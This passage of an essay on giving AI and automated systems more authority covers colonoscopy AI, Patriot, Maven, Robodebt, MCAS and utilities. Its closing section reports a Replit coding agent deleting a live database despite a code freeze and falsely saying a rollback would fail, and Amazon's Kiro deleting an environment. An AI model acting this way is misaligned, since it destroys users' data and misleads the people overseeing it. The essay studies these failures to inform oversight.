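The interruption rate alone doesn't measure how well users supervise an AI system. Suppose an experienced user interrupts 90 of 1,000 turns, and 20 of the 1,000 include a harmful action. A user who catches 18 of those 20 is an excellent supervisor, while one who interrupts at random would catch about two. The interruption rate is 9% in both cases, so researchers would also need the share of harmful actions that users catch. They could measure this by planting the same errors in the sessions of new and experienced users. They would also need to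 know whether users interrupted before the damage was done.

Changes in each user's settings over time would also help show whether users grant permission because the agent has earned it or are drifting into it. If the agent has earned it, users would grant permission mainly for tasks it has done well, keep closer control over critical systems, and tighten their rules after a serious error or a change of model. If they are drifting, permissions would spread to tasks where the agent has no record and stay in place after a near miss. Anthropic can link a user's Claude Code sessions, so it could look for these patterns.

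Nurses might not supervise AI systems well even if programmers do. Anthropic notes that software work is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare code before releasing it. To check whether a patient belongs in category 4, a nurse usually has to assess the patient.

### Losing the ability to take over

Even when people are right to trust a system, they get less practice doing its work and may do it less well when they have to take over.

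The most prominent evidence of this in medicine comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen, but the centres used it only on certain days.

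The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

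Other changes at the centres could explain some or all of the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload might have lowered detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find.

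The results with AI also raise doubts, because doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found a few months earlier, before it was introduced. If the software helps, this suggests that a change in patients or workload had lowered detection whether or not doctors used it. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggested that, if using AI makes doctors worse without it, trials comparing doctors with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because the skills of the comparison group have already declined.

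Osmani also doubted that doctors averaging over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. A missed adenoma would harm a patient just as much either way, but a hospital could probably correct a habit faster than it could rebuild a lost skill. Replying to letters about the study, the researchers called it hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise classifies the evidence as a signal from a single study rather than a demonstrated effect.

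A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the two countries' rates are not directly comparable.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
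|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian trial, none of the differences between the first and last columns was statistically significant. A moderate effect is still possible, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points.

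The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital that permanently withdraws a tool might see its staff recover, but one whose tool fails for an afternoon would depend on people who are still used to having it.

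Two other studies are more encouraging about learning. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a three-year study, called the results "a reassuring signal" because doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. However, doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

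van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of the published letters about the Polish study, argued that losing some practice is not necessarily harmful. Doctors who spend less effort spotting growths may spend more on examining hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about what they find. The danger comes when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need if the AI were absent or wrong. The letter recommends measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

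That practice could harm real patients. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 36.3% after its removal. If the AI caused that difference, doctors practising without it would miss polyps in about three more of every 100 patients. Simulated cases would avoid that harm, though doctors may behave differently when they know no patient is at risk.

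## Case histories from armed forces and utilities

Armed forces and utilities have few randomized trials like those in colonoscopy, because they cannot randomly assign wars or blackouts. Most of the evidence comes from the histories of particular systems.

### Patriot's automatic mode

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot (human-confirmed action). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, described how automatic mode became normal.

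The logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are easier to confuse. Early studies found that its software handled ambiguous cases badly, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step, so Patriot crews switched the system to automatic mode. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and the Army came to trust the system more than Hawley thought was warranted. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper but persuaded nobody. The Army then gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

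Late on March 22, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and shot it down, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence linked the loss to a fault in the system that identifies friendly aircraft and to "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology", according to The Register (2004).

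Commanders then added a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

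The new check failed because one order had two effects. A person acted before the shot, so an auditor could have said a human was in the loop. But the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, so the order was not an informed approval.

### What the investigators found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and it almost certainly stopped at least eight. The board found three faults behind the friendly-fire incidents. The identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Batteries had weak links to other radars and headquarters. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust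 the software.

That protocol would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine missiles appeared among about 41,000 coalition flights. Software that mistook only one friendly flight in 4,600 for a missile would therefore fire at as many friendly aircraft as missiles.

The two shootdowns amounted to one per 20,500 flights. At that rate, a test with 10,000 friendly flights would more likely than not have found no problem. But the shootdowns made up two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Commanders who looked only at the per-flight rate would have had little reason to worry.

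An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, saying there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the military buys and develops software, and uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four supporting cases. Hawley's evidence also partly fits that explanation, because automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, and better training alone would not have fixed that. The Defense Science Board recommended changes to the software, the displays and the training.

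### The price of demoting Patriot

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, quickly demoted the system by barring its crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This nearly disabled Patriot, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Hawley wrote that the coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

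An Army briefing that summer recommended manual operation and said "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley's *Patriot Wars* is critical but accepts that crews need a high level of automation against a large missile attack. The Army needed a mode that engaged ballistic missiles automatically and handled everything else cautiously, and crews who understood the difference.

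The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and as of 2017 similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Maven, from labels to strike options

Project Maven started in 2017 because the US military had more drone video than analysts could watch. Its first software found and labelled objects such as vehicles and people. Google helped develop it but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data company, took over as the main industry partner.

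Even an AI system that only labels objects can affect who gets killed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, described a 2019 US raid in Barisha, Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The three men inside were farm labourers on their way home, according to the survivor, who lost an arm. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

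Maven now includes the Maven Smart System, a single screen through which staff can move from finding a target to striking it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the steps:

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks possible targets in satellite or drone images | Checks the label |
| Plan | Proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons by time, distance and fuel | Chooses one |
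| Strike | Passes on the order | Gives the order |
| Assess | Shows video and other sensor data from the site | Judges the result |

Large language models now summarize documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026.

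Maven has moved from advice to human-confirmed action on Liu and Liu's ladder. It prepares strikes that a person can order from the same screen, but public accounts do not describe it ordering one itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that people "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

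Maven has also become much harder to do without. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to CSIS and Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make it a permanent budgeted programme by the end of the fiscal year. Maven became mission-critical by any reasonable standard, although it did not gain authority to fire.

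### How fast people approve targets

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the targeting speed of a celebrated 2003 cell that had more than 2,000. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. They hit 13,000 in 38 days.

The military has not published how long people spent on each target. If 20 people worked each of three eight-hour shifts in a day and did nothing but review 1,000 targets, they would have 480 hours, or about 29 minutes per target. If two people had to check each target, each person would have about 14 minutes. The real figures could be higher, because staff chose many targets long before the war, or much lower, because the same people also had to plan the strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026) for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed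 by AI* that the time available for review was "exceedingly small".

CSIS states that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or judgement. Its evidence covers speed, staff numbers and data sources, none of which measures how often targeting errors occur. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm after it reached Somalia in December 2017, and reported that harm increased. This does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and struck more often, and the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified. Total harm can rise even if the software makes each strike more accurate. If Maven halved the share of wrongly chosen targets but let forces strike ten times as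 many targets, they would hit five times as many wrong ones.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible.

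Accounts of the cause agree that US forces relied on outdated intelligence, which still described the site as a military facility, but differ on what Maven contributed.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the strike on the analysts behind a target list built up over decades. Newer satellite images showed extra walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search could have revealed the school. On this account, more use of AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new images of every site.

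Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the internal review, said in October that Maven had recommended the school as a target and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much, EconoTimes reported. They also said that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

Other reports describe warnings that had no effect. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarized a Los Angeles Times investigation. Three sources told CNN that staff ignored the targeting platform's repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence. They did so for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

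These accounts could all be true. Maven may have recommended the school because the database listed it as military, while the targeting platform flagged the entry as old. In that case, staff followed one output and dismissed another. Since the alert was right, a rule blocking any target with expired intelligence until someone rechecked it would have been better than telling staff to trust software less.

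But these accounts rest largely on anonymous sources, some of whom may be protecting a career or a programme. The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is also unclear. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti described it as scanning and summarizing documents within Maven. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that a person made the final decision, but he was giving his opinion. The results of the independent investigation reached Cooper's command in April, according to KEYT, but the Pentagon had not released them by November 26.

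A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that people should make decisions before an operation, with full information and no time pressure, instead of in the seconds of a live engagement. That would help in cases like Patriot. At Minab, though, people had classified the site years earlier, presumably without any rush, and it later became a school. Early decisions therefore need an expiry date and someone to check whether they still hold.

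### Who sets the limits on a military AI

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how far the military could expand Claude's role. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and Claude supplied Maven's language tools. Anthropic's terms restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

While renegotiating a July 2025 contract, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop those restrictions and permit "any lawful use", according to CSIS. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required military suppliers to remove Claude from products they used in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

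Two courts have reached different conclusions. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

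The case for the Pentagon is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights, and that commanders cannot depend on a tool whose maker might object during a war. The case for Anthropic is that a developer may know more than its customer about how a model fails, and should be free to refuse work it considers unsafe. A customer that disagrees can buy from someone else, and by mid-2026 SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had all agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

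Neither "any lawful use" nor a flat restriction makes Claude's promotion depend on its measured error rate. Most accounts suggest that a person approved the Minab strike, in which case Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not have applied. A supplier can prohibit customers from removing the approval step, but it has much less control over how carefully officers use it.

The dispute also showed how hard it is to replace a system after promoting it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had depended on a single AI vendor and that integrating others into classified systems took a lot of work. Replacing Claude would also leave Maven's users with a model whose errors they had not yet learned to recognize.

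### Google's data-centre cooling

The clearest published example of a company deliberately promoting an AI system in industrial plant comes from Google, whose data centres use pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove heat from computers. In 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced a system that recommended settings for this equipment. DeepMind had trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict energy use. It trained others to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could reject settings likely to exceed the plant's limits. In a live test, energy used for cooling fell by up to 40%.

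DeepMind's AI at first only recommended changes to data centre cooling, and operators decided whether to apply each one. They told DeepMind that they had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the work across more machines, but that carrying out its advice took too much effort and supervision. In 2018, DeepMind announced that the AI now controlled cooling directly at several data centres.

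Every five minutes, the AI reads thousands of sensors and chooses the settings predicted to use the least energy within the safety limits. It discards low-confidence actions. Software checks the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks it again before carrying it out. If something goes wrong, control passes to rule-based automation, and operators can switch the AI off at any time. DeepMind also confined the AI to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, giving up some energy savings for safety.

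Savings relative to the earlier baseline rose from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later. The 40% reported for the AI's advisory role was the best result of a test, while the 30% was an average in daily use, so the difference does not show that the AI did worse under direct control. Both figures came from Google. Tests in other buildings produced smaller savings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, working with the equipment maker Trane, reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites.

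Google could gather evidence quickly. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day and more than 3,000 in 11 days, although consecutive decisions are too similar to count as independent tests. Operators could see within minutes if a room was getting too warm, and could usually reverse the change before it did any damage.

An AI cooling system's average energy savings are weak evidence of how it will perform on the hottest day in a decade. In July 2022, when Britain passed 40°C for the first time, one of Google's London data centres lost several redundant cooling systems at once and had to shut down some of its computers. Google did not link the failure to AI control, but an AI trained mostly on data from normal weather would have had few examples of such heat to learn from.

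### Nuclear plants

In late 2024, PG&E began installing an AI tool from the company Atomic Canyon at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The tool searches the plant's technical documents for the ones a worker needs. PG&E estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year on such searches. The tool has no connection to the reactor controls, so it is at the lowest level of the ladder. A wrong answer could still mislead a worker who did not open the original document.

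Nuclear plants already use automation in critical roles. Conventional protection systems shut a reactor down without waiting for an operator's approval if, for example, its pressure goes outside set limits. Engineers can test that fixed logic much more thoroughly than a language model, whose answers may change with the wording of a question.

Letting AI run the reactor would also bring little benefit. Most US plants operate near full power for months at a time, so there are few adjustments for AI to improve. A serious accident, however, could cost billions and is too rare to appear in any trial. Along with the licensing rules, this helps explain why AI is still advisory at nuclear plants.

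### Power grids

In July 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, generative AI software from OATI. Engineers had been reading reports of out-of-service equipment, often down for planned maintenance, and working out what each outage meant for the grid. Genie reads and summarizes the reports, while engineers still make the decisions. OATI has described more autonomous uses as a later possibility, so outsiders could follow any promotion of the system from the start.

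Some grid equipment already acts by itself. Protective relays disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to approve. Tesla's Autobidder software trades electricity from large batteries, including one at Hornsdale in South Australia, without a trader confirming each bid. A bad bid loses money, but market rules and the battery's limits restrict the physical consequences. By contrast, an AI that chose which transmission lines to switch off could start a blackout that spread before anyone could reverse it.

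An advisory system can be mission-critical even if it has no authority to control equipment. On August 14, 2003, non-AI alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without warning. For more than an hour, operators took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was operating normally, even as lines failed and people telephoned to report trouble. The software failure contributed to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

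### Water companies

Water companies give AI a larger role than nuclear plants do, though the role varies by task. In England, Southern Water uses software from StormHarvester to compare sewer levels with those expected from recent rainfall. An unexpected rise may mean a blockage, and staff decide whether to send a crew. The system is still advisory partly because the next step is physical work, and a needless visit wastes time and money.

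K-water, South Korea's state water company, lets AI adjust chemical doses and other parts of the process at its Hwaseong treatment plant under staff supervision. Delegation is easier to justify there than on a transmission grid because treatment takes hours, and continuous measurements of water quality can reveal many errors before the water leaves the plant. This safeguard depends on working sensors and on staff who can still dose the water by hand, so a utility should check both before it lets the AI take over.

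### How the cases compare

| System | Who acts | Time to decide | Can people undo an error? | Rare event that matters most | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, automatic mode | Software, unless stopped | Seconds to minutes | Only by aborting in flight | A friendly aircraft that looks like a missile | Public summary; full report classified |
| Maven | A person, from prepared options | Unpublished | No, after a strike | A protected site listed as military | Very little |
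| Google cooling | Software | Five minutes | Usually | Extreme heat or several failures at once | The company's own results |
| Diablo Canyon search | A person | Minutes or longer | Usually, before work starts | A wrong document in a safety task | Company statements |
| California outage software | A person | Minutes to days | Usually, before switching | A missed outage on a stressed grid | Pilot announcements |
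| Hwaseong water plant | Software, with supervision | Minutes to hours | Often, before water leaves | Faulty sensors during a dosing error | Company statements |

Speed is the usual argument for removing people from decisions, and it is a good one for ballistic missile defense. Google had a different reason, since its operators had five minutes between decisions but found the work tedious. It is also unclear why targeting must be fast when a building has been on a list for years. An organization that cites speed should have to specify which decisions are urgent and keep slower review for the others.

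Reversibility seems a better guide. Google and K-water delegated decisions that their staff could usually correct before serious harm. Patriot's crews had only seconds to abort, and nobody can reverse a strike on a school. But someone has to notice an error before it can be corrected, and FirstEnergy's operators did not notice in time.

Military cases are the hardest to learn from because of secrecy. Less than two years after the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board published a summary that other forces could use to learn about automatic mode. But nine months after Minab, officers elsewhere who use Maven had no official account of whether its recommendations contributed. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". If the military checks but keeps the answer secret, allies and other users of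 the software cannot correct the same fault.

### What a single history can show

A detailed case history can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. In April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 when an order to ready a launcher also fired it. This single case disproved an argument a commander might have made until then, that keeping launchers on standby guaranteed a human decision before every shot. It also gave designers a specific problem to fix, since one order should not have done both things.

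Case histories cannot give a reliable failure rate, and they rarely show what would have happened otherwise. If Patriot had stayed in semi-automatic mode, its crews might have spared both aircraft but let a ballistic missile through to a crowded base. Google came closer to knowing what would have happened otherwise because, unlike an army in battle, it could turn its recommendations on and off and compare the energy bills.

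Hawley's 1992 warning is impressive, but it is a single case. Experts warn about many systems, and people remember the warnings that came true. To judge how much weight such warnings deserve, the Army would need a record of all of them, including those about systems that later worked well.

The published cases are also a biased sample. Google chose to announce a success, and the Patriot shootdowns became public because they killed allied aircrew. Navies have kept automatic guns on ships for decades, but official inquiries seldom cover the years without friendly fire. They also seldom cover a utility that tries AI control for a month, dislikes it and quietly switches it off.

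## Inquiries into promotions that went wrong in agencies and firms

The Pentagon can keep its findings on Minab secret, but civilian agencies and companies often have to answer to auditors, courts or commissions. Those bodies can obtain documents written before anything went wrong, so their reports are among the best evidence of what an organization knew when it removed a human step.

Three of the best-documented cases, Michigan's MiDAS, Australia's Robodebt and Boeing's MCAS, involved systems that used fixed, human-written rules rather than learned models. An expert who read the rules could have worked out what the system would do in a given case. These cases are good evidence of how organizations remove human checks, but not of how a language model makes mistakes.

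### Fraud findings without an investigator

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Until then, when an employer's records did not match a worker's benefit claim, staff investigated and decided whether the worker had committed fraud. MiDAS identified the mismatch, sent the worker a questionnaire, and itself issued a finding of fraud if the answers looked suspicious or the worker did not reply in time. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. The agency could demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

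This was a deliberate promotion straight to delegated action. Bridge Michigan reported that the state's design for the system left out human oversight.

A state review later found that 93% of the fraud accusations were wrong in cases the computer had decided, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agency's staff could have caught the problem by reinvestigating just ten accusations before sending them out, since they could have expected about nine to be false.

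Cases in which staff took part also had high error rates. When the agency finished its review in 2017, it had found errors in 85% of about 40,000 cases decided by the computer and 44% of about 22,600 cases with some human involvement. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's May progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gave a reversal rate of 47.5% for the cases reviewed so far that year. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly what the staff contributed. But a human step that leaves almost half of fraud accusations wrong is a poor safeguard. The staff probably started from the computer's flag and the same unanswered questionnaire.

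MiDAS made accusations by itself for almost two years. In the fall of 2015, the agency said employees would start double-checking its findings, FOX 17 (2016) reported. A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them of fraud. People who do not know why they were accused will struggle to appeal, and appeals were one of the main ways the agency could have learned of its mistakes. The 93% figure did not become public until December 2016.

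Michigan agreed to broad reforms in 2017. After the state's supreme court ruled that claimants could seek damages, the state paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action. The agency may also have overcorrected. Bridge Michigan reported that a later audit found the agency had removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services made a similar change in 2015. It had long compared people's welfare records with their tax returns. When the two did not match, an officer would usually look for payslips or ask the employer what the person had earned and when. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the person had to explain the mismatch. If they did not, software estimated their earnings by *income averaging*, which spreads a year's income evenly over the year.

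Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and correctly reports no income while she receives benefits from January to June. Averaging spreads her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The software treats her as having hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and calculates a debt, although her reports and the tax office's figure are both correct. The method fails for anyone whose income varies, which is common among people who need benefits for part of a year.

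The royal commission that investigated Australia's Robodebt scheme, which involved no machine learning, described it as "a system of business rules" and extremely rigid, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The commission also found that removing people from the process at the outset was "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business.

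Government lawyers had advised officials in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging alone did not fit the law. The lawyers' magazine LSJ reported that on February 20, 2015, the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document mentioning that the law might need to change. The proposal that later went to Cabinet left out both the legal problem and the plan to use averaging, and the commission found it misleading.

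Robodebt also began as a pilot, in 2015, and grew in later budgets, according to the record of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. A pilot that counts the debts raised will look successful whether or not people owe the money. To find out whether they did, the department would have had to sample the debts and get the payslips, which was the work the scheme was meant to avoid.

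Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (APRA, 2024), an overview of the findings by Australia's financial regulator. Meanwhile, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed those rulings nor applied them to everyone else. In 2018, the department's head raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with its chief counsel, according to a report by Australia's anti-corruption commission (NACC, 2026).

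In November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case brought by Deanna Amato, the Australian government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging. It later refunded the money. The government had plenty of information but took years to act on it, whereas the delay in Michigan may have come partly from ignorance.

### A flight-control function that grew

MCAS is software on Boeing's 737 MAX that can push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It always acted without the pilots' approval. Boeing promoted it during development by giving it more power.

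The early version of MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when two kinds of sensor showed an extreme manoeuvre. Boeing then found it also needed MCAS at low speeds, so it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let a single sensor, which measures the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, trigger the software. Boeing also weakened a safeguard that let pilots of earlier 737s interrupt an automatic nose-down movement by pulling back on the control column. On the MAX, pulling back did not stop MCAS.

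Boeing did not redo its safety assessments for the more powerful version of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The assessments depended on how fast pilots would react. If pilots need ten seconds or more to counter certain failures, regulators treat those failures as catastrophic and require special safeguards. In an early simulator session, one Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds. Boeing eventually concluded that pilots would respond within four seconds, which put the failure in a less severe category. It did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the early simulator trials.

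In terms of the residual-harm formula, Boeing assumed that pilots would have a catch rate close to 100%, even though they did not know what they were supposed to catch. *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2020) reported that U.S. House investigators accused the company of "concealing the very existence of MCAS" from pilots.

The MAX entered service in May 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people, and regulators grounded the fleet.

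The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's announcement of its findings, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, but its technical criticisms match what the FAA later required. The FAA kept the automation but narrowed its permissions. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and can't move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counteract with the column.

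### Coding agents with too much access

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, spent 12 days building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin told the agent in plain English that there was a code freeze, meaning it should change nothing. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

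The freeze was only a written instruction to the agent. No permission setting prevented the deletion, and no person had to approve it. The agent also incorrectly reported to Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025). If Lemkin had relied on the agent's report, the loss might have become permanent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", NDTV reported. The company began separating development databases from those holding live data, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes limit what the agent can do without relying on a person to watch it.

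The facts are less clear at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a customer-facing system had been down for 13 hours in December after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate" the environment. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year* quotes one source as saying that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

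Amazon responded that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon also told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

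These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. If both are accurate, Kiro chose a destructive action and a permission setting allowed it. Amazon argued that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem with that role. The role would have allowed anyone using it to delete the environment, but an engineer might not have chosen to, and Amazon has not published the logs that might show whether one would have. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests it thought a human check had been missing.

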